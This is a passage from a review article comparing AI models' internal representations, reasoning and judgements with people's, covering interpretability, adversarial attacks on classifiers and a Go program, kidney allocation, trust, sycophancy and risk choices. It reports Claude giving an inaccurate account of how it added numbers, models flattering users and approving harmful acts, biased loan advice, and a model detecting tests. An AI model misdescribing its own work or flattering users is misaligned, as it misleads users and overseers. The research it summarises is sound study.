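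Later work has narrowed this claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when nothing is shared. Wide networks get positive scores by chance, and deep ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level. On one popular global score, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour matching, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place things.

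*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions the neighbour result. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. With 15 million pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The share of matching neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both worked on images, or both on text, kept agreeing as the set grew, so the test isn't simply too strict to pass. Vision and language models share the broad categories but arrange the detail differently.

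*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the shared design of the networks. The trained models were similar mainly in how they took in a problem, and the similarity did not extend to how they worked out an answer.

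The most recent test is more favorable to the hypothesis. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether models act on their representations in the same way. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on some words and tested it on others. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a language model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures, and added it to that model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The second model answered "elephant".

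The method does not depend on the second model having learned from pictures paired with text, since it also worked on 19 image classifiers that had never trained on text. Murphy and Brostow used a similarity score corrected for the inflation that width causes, so that part of Gröger and colleagues' criticism largely does not apply to their result. The swap between a dog and an elephant is coarse, though, so it provides little evidence about the fine detail on which Koepke and colleagues found disagreement.

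Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. They may agree because they all learn from text people wrote, photographs people took or labels people chose.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection to similarity scores, arguing that scores based on which things vary together can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity appears whenever an animal is a horse, and also when it is a cow on a dark night, the pattern could stand for "horse" or for "horse or cow on a dark night". Similarly, the complaints agent from earlier may have a pattern that appears for both satisfied customers and polite ones. Satisfaction and politeness go together in most emails, so a high similarity score would not show which one the pattern stands for.

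### Same answer, different method

Another approach is to trace how a model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so they built a stand-in for the model with 30 million "features", which often correspond to single concepts. They mapped which features influenced which others, then checked the map by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

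Some of the researchers' findings seem similar to how people think. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

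To add 36 and 59, Claude used two processes in parallel. One estimated that the answer was somewhere in the low nineties. The other used something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's own summary of the work, suggests that this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

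People misdescribe their own thinking too, so the mismatch alone doesn't make Claude unlike us. The method is better evidence of a difference, and other models do something comparable. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a corkscrew. They propose that the models add by rotating around it, the way a clock hand moves forward by a number of hours. Presumably nobody designed this method, and few people would think of using it.

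Comparisons of written reasoning also find differences. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) compared how models and people reasoned about the same kinds of problem. People broke problems into nested parts and checked their progress, while models mostly worked forward one step at a time. The gap was widest on loosely defined problems with no single right answer. But the study compared what people and models wrote down, which can differ from the computation behind it, as the addition example shows.

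### Mistakes no person would make

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system fail. In the best-known kind, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier confidently gives the wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this happens because classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see. As a test, they altered pictures so that a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The labels made no sense to people, but the new classifier did much better than chance at labelling ordinary pictures correctly. So at least some of these failures happen because classifiers use patterns that people don't.

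Superhuman skill doesn't remove the problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it played badly by ordinary standards. It led KataGo into blunders, most of which came from misjudging a group of stones that formed a ring. Strong human players learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including training KataGo against the attack. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

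Attackers have to search for these inputs, and an ordinary user may never encounter one. ImageNet-A is more worrying for unintended harm because its pictures are unaltered photographs. Retraining by Muttenthaler and colleagues reduced those errors but did not eliminate them.

### What people expect of a model

A strange failure does less damage if the user can predict it. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied whether people can predict such failures, as described in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024). They showed participants a question that a person or language model had answered correctly or incorrectly, then asked whether the same person or model would answer a related question correctly. They collected nearly 19,000 predictions across 79 tasks.

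Participants predicted other people well and language models much worse. We know which abilities usually go together in people. Someone who can invert a matrix can almost certainly do simple sums, so we assume the same of a model, but a model's abilities don't have to cluster that way. Participants also changed their minds more when a model got something wrong than when it got something right.

As a result, simpler models did better than very large ones like GPT-4 in situations where wrong answers count for more. Rambachan explains that a better model can almost trick people into believing it will do well on related questions when it won't. In the same way, after watching the agent write a dozen excellent replies, the manager of the complaints inbox may reasonably conclude that it can tell when a customer is angry, because any clerk who wrote so well could.

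Rambachan thinks people may get better at this with practice. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones fail less often on simple questions. Users therefore get fewer bad surprises, but they also have more reason to trust the models, so their expectations may not have become more accurate.

### How far researchers can see inside

Evidence from inside a network covers only a small part of what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in these cases they saw only a fraction of the mechanism, and they studied it through a stand-in model that imperfectly matches the real one. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The addition result shows that such methods exist in a model,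 but not how common they are.

Some of the apparent strangeness of models may also come from the tools used to study them. One image network had a neuron that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed arbitrary. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in October 2026 that the neuron detects pointy things. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann or a snail's shell. In 2023, Cammarata had made sense of only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

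If he is right, models use concepts that people can understand, even if we wouldn't have chosen them ourselves. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a meaningful advance but warns that the early and late figures do not measure the same thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding single neurons can guarantee a complete understanding of a model, because a neuron that responds to pointy things could do something quite different in combination with others.

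Nanda's own team had already given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes its move towards methods that researchers can check against concrete safety tasks on today's models. Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

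## Where do models' judgements differ from people's?

When models and people are given the same cases, they usually agree on the clear ones. They differ more when two considerations conflict, and details of wording that people ignore can change a model's answer.

### Who should get the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The cases came from earlier surveys of people, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with people's. In the first experiment, each model judged the same 14 cases 60 times. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many family members depended on them.

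Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. Their answers about dependants were more erratic. Most people chose the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer. Given two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with a single dependant and one with two, it picked the patient with one in 92% of runs. This fell to 30% when the researchers set the randomness of its answers to zero.

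The second experiment made the traits conflict. The researchers created eight patients who varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission), and asked for a choice between the two patients in every possible pair. They compared 289 people with 30 runs of each model. People and models agreed on the top two patients and the bottom two. Among the other four, people generally put age first, but they weighed it against the other traits, and sometimes chose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

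Several models gave one trait priority over all the others. Both DeepSeek models ranked every younger patient above every older one. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker, whatever their age or health. This kind of ordering is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro put the eight patients in the same order as people did.

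Which trait a model put first could also depend on the set-up. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers, much as a person filling in a survey remembers theirs. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put age first instead of drinking.

A third set of cases, which 150 people had answered, included some where one patient was better on every factor. More than 90% of people typically agreed on these, and so did the models. On cases that had divided people, most models often chose the less popular option. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

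### Flipping a coin

Models decline to choose between patients far less often than people do. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 62 people which of two patients should get a kidney and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. The participants chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, about 30%. When Dickerson and colleagues offered models the same option, the models almost never took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still far less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

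People may flip a coin between two patients even when they don't think the two are equally deserving. McElfresh and colleagues tested this with a second group of 60 people who had to choose. If a flip meant a tie, splitting the first group's flips equally between the two patients should have given the same result as the second group's choices. But the less popular patients got about 23% of the vote when the flips were split, against 17% when people had to choose. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Penn State's account of the model study, Hosseini suggests that people may flip because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. A model that never flips the coin may therefore lack this reluctance, rather than being surer of the answer.

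Extra training can make models flip a coin instead of choosing, but often not in the cases where people do. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The models then flipped often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

### How far people disagree with one another

Any gap between models and people should be judged against how much people disagree with one another. In the 14 kidney cases, people departed from their group's most common answer 17.31% of the time, while models departed from their own most common answer between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues consider this a failing, because a hospital that consulted one system repeatedly would never hear the minority view.

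Sixty runs of one model are more like one person answering sixty times than like sixty people, and one person would probably be fairly consistent too. The figures therefore don't show that a model is more rigid than an individual. They matter more when many institutions use the same system, because the same kind of patient could then lose every time.

The human answers are also an imperfect standard. The participants were ordinary survey-takers, mostly from Western countries, not chosen for medical knowledge. Real allocation also depends on factors such as organ compatibility, which these cases left out.

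### Deciding whom to trust

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, and put the same situations to 1,000 people. The situations involved rating a manager, lending money to a business owner, donating to someone starting a non-profit, joining a guided trip or leaving children with a babysitter. The text described the person as high or low in competence, kindness and integrity, and also varied their age, gender and religion.

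Models and people broadly agreed on which traits deserve trust, but those traits had a stronger effect on the models' judgements. The gap between scores for a competent manager and an incompetent one averaged 3.58 points for the models and 1.57 for people. In the loan scenario, the correlation between competence and the amount lent was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for people. People also tended to form a single overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect, so a babysitter who seemed competent also seemed kind and honest. The models kept the three traits more separate.

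The models also treated otherwise identical people differently. Most recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Being Jewish added between $2,000 and $14,000 to a loan, depending on the model, and being 60 rather than 20 added up to $1,700 to a donation. These effects appeared mostly in the two scenarios about money. Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent effects in people's judgements.

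That last finding is less certain than the others. The 1,000 people were spread over five scenarios and gave much noisier answers, so a bias of a few thousand dollars would be harder to detect. The study is good evidence that these models were biased, but weaker evidence that people are less biased.

Models also disagreed with each other. In the tasks about money, some rewarded kindness and others penalised it. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas involving traits such as gender and race, and found that preferences depended on both the model and the dilemma. A result for one model may not hold for another, even one from the same company.

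### Saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared the moral choices of models and people. The preprint's first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. Where a moral rule conflicted with the better overall outcome, they had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing, known as omission bias.

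Most dilemmas ask whether to act, so a preference for doing nothing looks the same as a preference for the word "no". A second study, with 490 people, varied the phrasing while keeping the physical action the same. It confirmed the omission bias, but every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, which people did not do. A model with this bias leans towards no whether the manager of the complaints inbox asks "Should we pay this refund?" or "Should we refuse this refund?", so the customer is more likely to get the money if the manager asks the second question. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas, and people showed neither.

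Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the two options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested models on dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. The models' choices differed from people's, sometimes strongly, and varied with the language of the question.

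People are sensitive to wording too, so a fair test would reword the questions for both people and models and check that the gap between them is bigger than the differences caused by rewording. Oh and Demberg's criticism most weakens claims that a model holds a particular moral view. It weakens the finding about "no" much less, because that finding is itself about wording. In the kidney study, the order of the cases or of the patients affected the models' preferences almost only when the patients had different numbers of dependants.

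Researchers also have to decide what to do when a model won't answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, so the researchers sent a standard message asking them to pick an option. An ordinary user might have stopped at the refusal and never seen the answer used in the comparison.

### Money and probability

A difference between models and people is easier to interpret when a question has an accepted right answer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 well-known questions from psychology to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They called an answer rational if it followed standard economic theory, and human-like if it departed from the theory in the way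 most people do.

One preference question has two parts. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and can either take $500 more or accept an even chance of winning $1,000 more. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and can either lose $500 or accept an even chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both parts in every run.

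One of the belief questions tested for the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails. All four of these models answered it correctly every time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely newer models were than older ones, and larger models than smaller ones, to give each kind of answer.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
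|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger against smaller models | −33 | +22 (not statistically significant) | +24 | −16 |

More advanced models were more like people in their choices about risk but less so in their reasoning about facts. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human approval explains the first trend and that more data and computing power explain the second, but they did not test either explanation.

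The models may also have seen these questions in training, since some date from the 1970s. Bini and colleagues partly addressed this with a newer task, in which models forecast the next values in a randomly generated series. The larger models again made mostly rational short-term forecasts, while the smaller ones exaggerated how long each change would last, as people do. In longer-term forecasts, the larger models also exaggerated this.

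Telling a model to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers only a little, by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. Adding a summary of the best-known human errors, with a warning to avoid them, made the answers to three of the questions about risk less rational.

### Telling users they are right

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). On 3,027 requests for personal advice, advice columnists and popular answers on the forum site Reddit approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average about 48 percentage points higher. The models also approved of 47% of the potentially harmful acts described in a set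 of 6,560 statements. In one of these statements, a user was thinking of copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

These rates count only the replies that GPT-4o scored as clearly approving or disapproving. For the median model, that left 885 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

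The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models therefore often disagreed with the forum. However, random answers would have sided with the writer about 50% of the time, and the set contained no posts whose writers the forum had cleared, so the advice requests are better evidence that the models lean towards the user.

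Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how approval affects the person who receives it. In the first two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

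| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Neither the tone of the reply nor being told that an AI had written it made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up.

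The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some of the gap may therefore come from the second chatbot making people feel guilty, including some who may have done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline, but say that readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people said they would do, but did not check whether those people later reconciled.

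Even so, this is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model's judgement can cause unintended harm. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Training on human approval would reward such replies, although nobody involved wants to prolong the user's quarrels.

### Is a different verdict a worse one?

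A judgement is mistaken if it changes with something irrelevant to the case, such as the labels on the options in a moral dilemma, or a borrower's gender in a loan decision when everything else about the borrower is the same. We can recognise these errors without knowing what people would say, although it helps to know whether people make them too.

Most of the belief questions that Bini and colleagues asked have a correct answer, so a model that avoids the usual human mistake on them has done better than people. It is less clear that such a model would be better at a job. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people rely on mental shortcuts partly because they often work, and suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice.

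The preference questions are harder to interpret. Choosing differently in the two parts of the $1,500 question is inconsistent, because the outcomes are the same. But preferring a certain $1,500 to a gamble is not a mistake, and neither was the customer's decision to pay extra for her warranty.

People's preferences between verdicts don't settle the matter either. *A moral Turing test* asked 153 people to guess which verdicts and written reasons came from 30 other people and which from two GPT-3.5 models. Dickerson and colleagues, reviewing such research, report that people often find a model's moral advice more balanced or empathetic than human advice, but may discount a judgement if they believe a machine made it. However, Cheng and colleagues' participants also preferred the replies that flattered them. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers on the study of moral biases, told PsyPost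 that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling".

For many of the moral cases, neither the model nor the majority can be shown to be right. The surveys don't establish whether a 30-year-old who drinks heavily should get a kidney before a 70-year-old who hardly drinks, and matching most of the 289 participants would not make a model correct. Similarly, the models' greater altruism might be admirable in someone deciding what to do with their own money, but unhelpful in an adviser whose client has asked how to protect their own interests. Dickerson and colleagues argue that in cases like these a model should present the range of reasonable answers and make the disagreement visible, because someone reading a single confident recommendation can't tell that the answer is disputed.

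## How well do models predict and explain what people do?

A model can judge a case differently from most people and still accurately predict how most people would judge it. An agent that acts for someone needs this ability to work out what the person wants and how they will react.

Psychologists distinguish forward modelling, which uses what someone wants and believes to predict what they will choose, from inverse modelling, which infers what they want from what they chose. The complaints agent does forward modelling when it predicts whether a customer will accept a £50 refund, and inverse modelling when it infers from her acceptance that she is satisfied. Both depend on an idea of how people turn what they want and believe into choices.

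### Two choices that don't fit together

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two choices that most people make inconsistently. Offered a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, most people take the sure 3,000. Offered a 20% chance of 4,000 or a 25% chance of 3,000, most people choose the chance of 4,000.

Suppose that a person always picks the option that is worth more to them on average. Money need not be worth its face value, so let u(3,000) and u(4,000) be whatever the two sums are worth to this person, and let winning nothing be worth 0. Taking the sure 3,000 means that

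u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 means that

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides of the last line by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000). This contradicts the line above it, so no fixed values for the two amounts fit both choices.

The inconsistency arises because the long-odds pair is the other pair with a lottery in front of it. If you have one chance in four of being offered the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and otherwise get nothing, the sure 3,000 becomes a 25% chance of 3,000 and the gamble becomes a 20% chance of 4,000. A consistent maximiser would choose the same way with or without the lottery. People often don't, because they are drawn to certainty, and with the lottery both options are risky.

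A system that assumes people maximise consistently must therefore misread such a person. If it sees her take the sure 3,000, it will buy her the 25% ticket, which she doesn't want. If it sees her choose the 20% ticket, it will gamble away her sure 3,000. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help, because if people pick the better option more often than the worse one, most of them should favour the same sum in both pairs. The system needs a more accurate model of how people turn preferences into choices, and researchers have proved that it cannot get one from behaviour alone.

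Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to gamble on unlikely gains and avoid the risk of unlikely losses, and to do the reverse when the gain or loss is fairly likely. The customer who paid extra to insure against an unlikely repair bill fits this pattern.

### Predicting 9,831 gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models predict that people will choose like this. They took 9,831 gambling problems from a large existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. Five models predicted which option a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

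The researchers compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the choices of a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value. The table shows the correlations.

| Who chose or predicted | With the expected-value rule | With people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
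| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, step by step | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

Reasoning step by step made GPT-4o somewhat better at predicting what people do, but mostly led it to treat the question as arithmetic. When GPT-4o was asked to predict a monkey's choices, its step-by-step predictions followed the rule less closely, at 0.87, and matched real people better than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.63 against 0.53 to 0.55).

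The wording of the question may explain part of the result. It described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that took this literally would calculate expected values. GPT-4o also picked a single option for each problem, which makes it easier to match a rule that does the same. But when GPT-4o was asked what percentage of people would choose each option, its step-by-step answers still correlated 0.85 with the expected-value rule and only 0.58 with people's choices. The participants also had a reason to maximize their winnings, because their bonus depended on them, yet they did not consistently follow expected value.

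### Working out what someone likes

To test inverse modelling, Liu and colleagues borrowed an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Someone who takes a single black sweet over a bag holding a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one probably loves black sweets, but taking it when there is no other bag reveals nothing.

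The standard model of this inference starts with a forward model, in which people usually choose whatever they like best, and reverses it with Bayes' rule:

P(likes | choice) ∝ P(choice | likes) × P(likes)

A set of preferences becomes more believable if someone with those preferences would probably have made the choice, and if the preferences were plausible to begin with. Jern and colleagues found that this model's rankings correlated 0.98 with people's. We therefore interpret what others do as if they were nearly perfect at choosing.

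Language models do much the same. GPT-4o compared the 47 choices two at a time, and after step-by-step reasoning its ranking correlated 0.97 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.87 in a version where the bags contained electric shocks that the chooser wanted to avoid.

The models therefore share a mistake that people make about one another, which helps to explain why their accounts of human behaviour sound right even when their predictions are poor. Human checks are weakest against errors that the checker shares. The manager of the complaints inbox might read the agent's reasoning that the customer was better off with a refund and find nothing wrong with it, because he would have reasoned the same way about somebody else's warranty.

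The evidence for this shared mistake is stronger for inference than for prediction. Liu and colleagues never asked people to predict the 9,831 choices, so they could not compare human forecasts with the models'. They cite David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others really are. This error is in the same direction as the models', but its size may differ.

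Bags of sweets also leave out what the person knew at the time, which an agent usually has to work out. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a walker looking for a meal. The walker passes an open Chinese restaurant, goes on until the Japanese one comes into view, finds it closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. The natural reading is that the walker wanted Japanese food most and Chinese food next. GPT-4o divided its confidence among 20 possible explanations and gave this one 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have received in an even split.

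Gelpí and colleagues then had GPT-4o estimate only how likely each of the walker's steps would be under each explanation, while a program combined the estimates with Bayes' rule. The right explanation now got a probability of 48.4%. Two other methods that let the model reason in several rounds increased the probability that the walker preferred Chinese food, the final choice. An AI agent could similarly infer that a customer prefers a refund when she takes one only because nobody has offered her a working oven.

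### Guessing what other people will guess

People's choices often depend on what they expect others to do. Economists study this with a game called the beauty contest, in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the best number about 33. If everyone worked that out and chose 33, the best number would be 22, and repeating this step leads toward 0. Real players usually stop after one or two steps.

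In *Strategizing with AI* (*Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, 2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave five models 16 versions of the game that researchers had already run with people. Each model answered each version 50 times. The prompt described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and education as them. The table gives the average number chosen in four versions with 18 players, and the number that would have won against the human average.

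| Opponents and target | People | Winning number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 42.1 |
| Undergraduates, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 41.8 |
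| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 37.8 |

Every model except Llama chose lower numbers than people almost throughout. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these models overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are, but this conclusion is less general than it sounds, because a player who predicts people well should also choose a lower number than they do. Several models came close to the winning number on average against the students, but all four went too low against the game theorists, as if specialists would follow the logic nearly to the end.

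The models were worse at imitating people than at playing against them, even though the prompt asked each one to play as a member of the group. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Gemini's average of 13.4 looks almost perfect, but its answers had a standard deviation of 19.5.

Other versions described the opponents' mood. In the original experiment, angry people chose higher numbers than calm ones, and all five models also chose higher numbers against angry opponents than against calm ones. Sadness made little difference to people's choices, but GPT-4o's average rose from 22.2 against calm opponents to 31.0 against sad ones, and Gemini's rose from 7.2 to 25.9. GPT-4o and Gemini seem to have applied a plausible but wrong idea about sad people.

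With only two players, a guess of 0 can never lose, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. About 10% of students and 37% of conference-goers chose 0. None of the five models had an average guess close to 0.

### What newer models do

The models in these studies date from 2024, and developers have since trained many models to reason at length before they answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made choices that correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of a player that always maximises its expected payoff. People's choices correlated 0.14 with that player's, and no leading model's choices correlated more than 0.42 with people's.

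The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably bring out the ways people depart from the theory, so the 0.14 is lower than it would be for everyday choices. But the split among models seems robust. Its likely cause is practice at mathematical reasoning, based on comparisons between pairs of open models that differed mainly in their training. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models answered more rationally when they reasoned at length. Bini and colleagues found that newer models made more human-like choices about risk, but they tested models only up to 2024.

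*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), however, found that models show the human pattern that Kahneman and Tversky described, but its strength depended on the scenario. Choices about sport and military action gave quite different results from choices about economics and careers.

These experiments measured what models choose for themselves, not what they expect people to choose. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two hardly differed. GPT-4o's own step-by-step choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected-value rule, and its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94. If that link still holds, the newest models will overestimate people's consistency even more. It may not hold, since *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models have become better at predicting human behaviour even though they still decide differently. Neither that study nor the one by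 Ge and colleagues asked newer models to predict the original 9,831 choices, which would test this directly.

### Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want. The classic test is a story about a false belief. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to the green one. A child who understands that Maxi can be wrong will expect him to look for it in the blue cupboard.

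Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 stories of this kind, which a research assistant had written from scratch so that the models could not have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to a story could make a model fail. In one familiar story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she expected chocolate.

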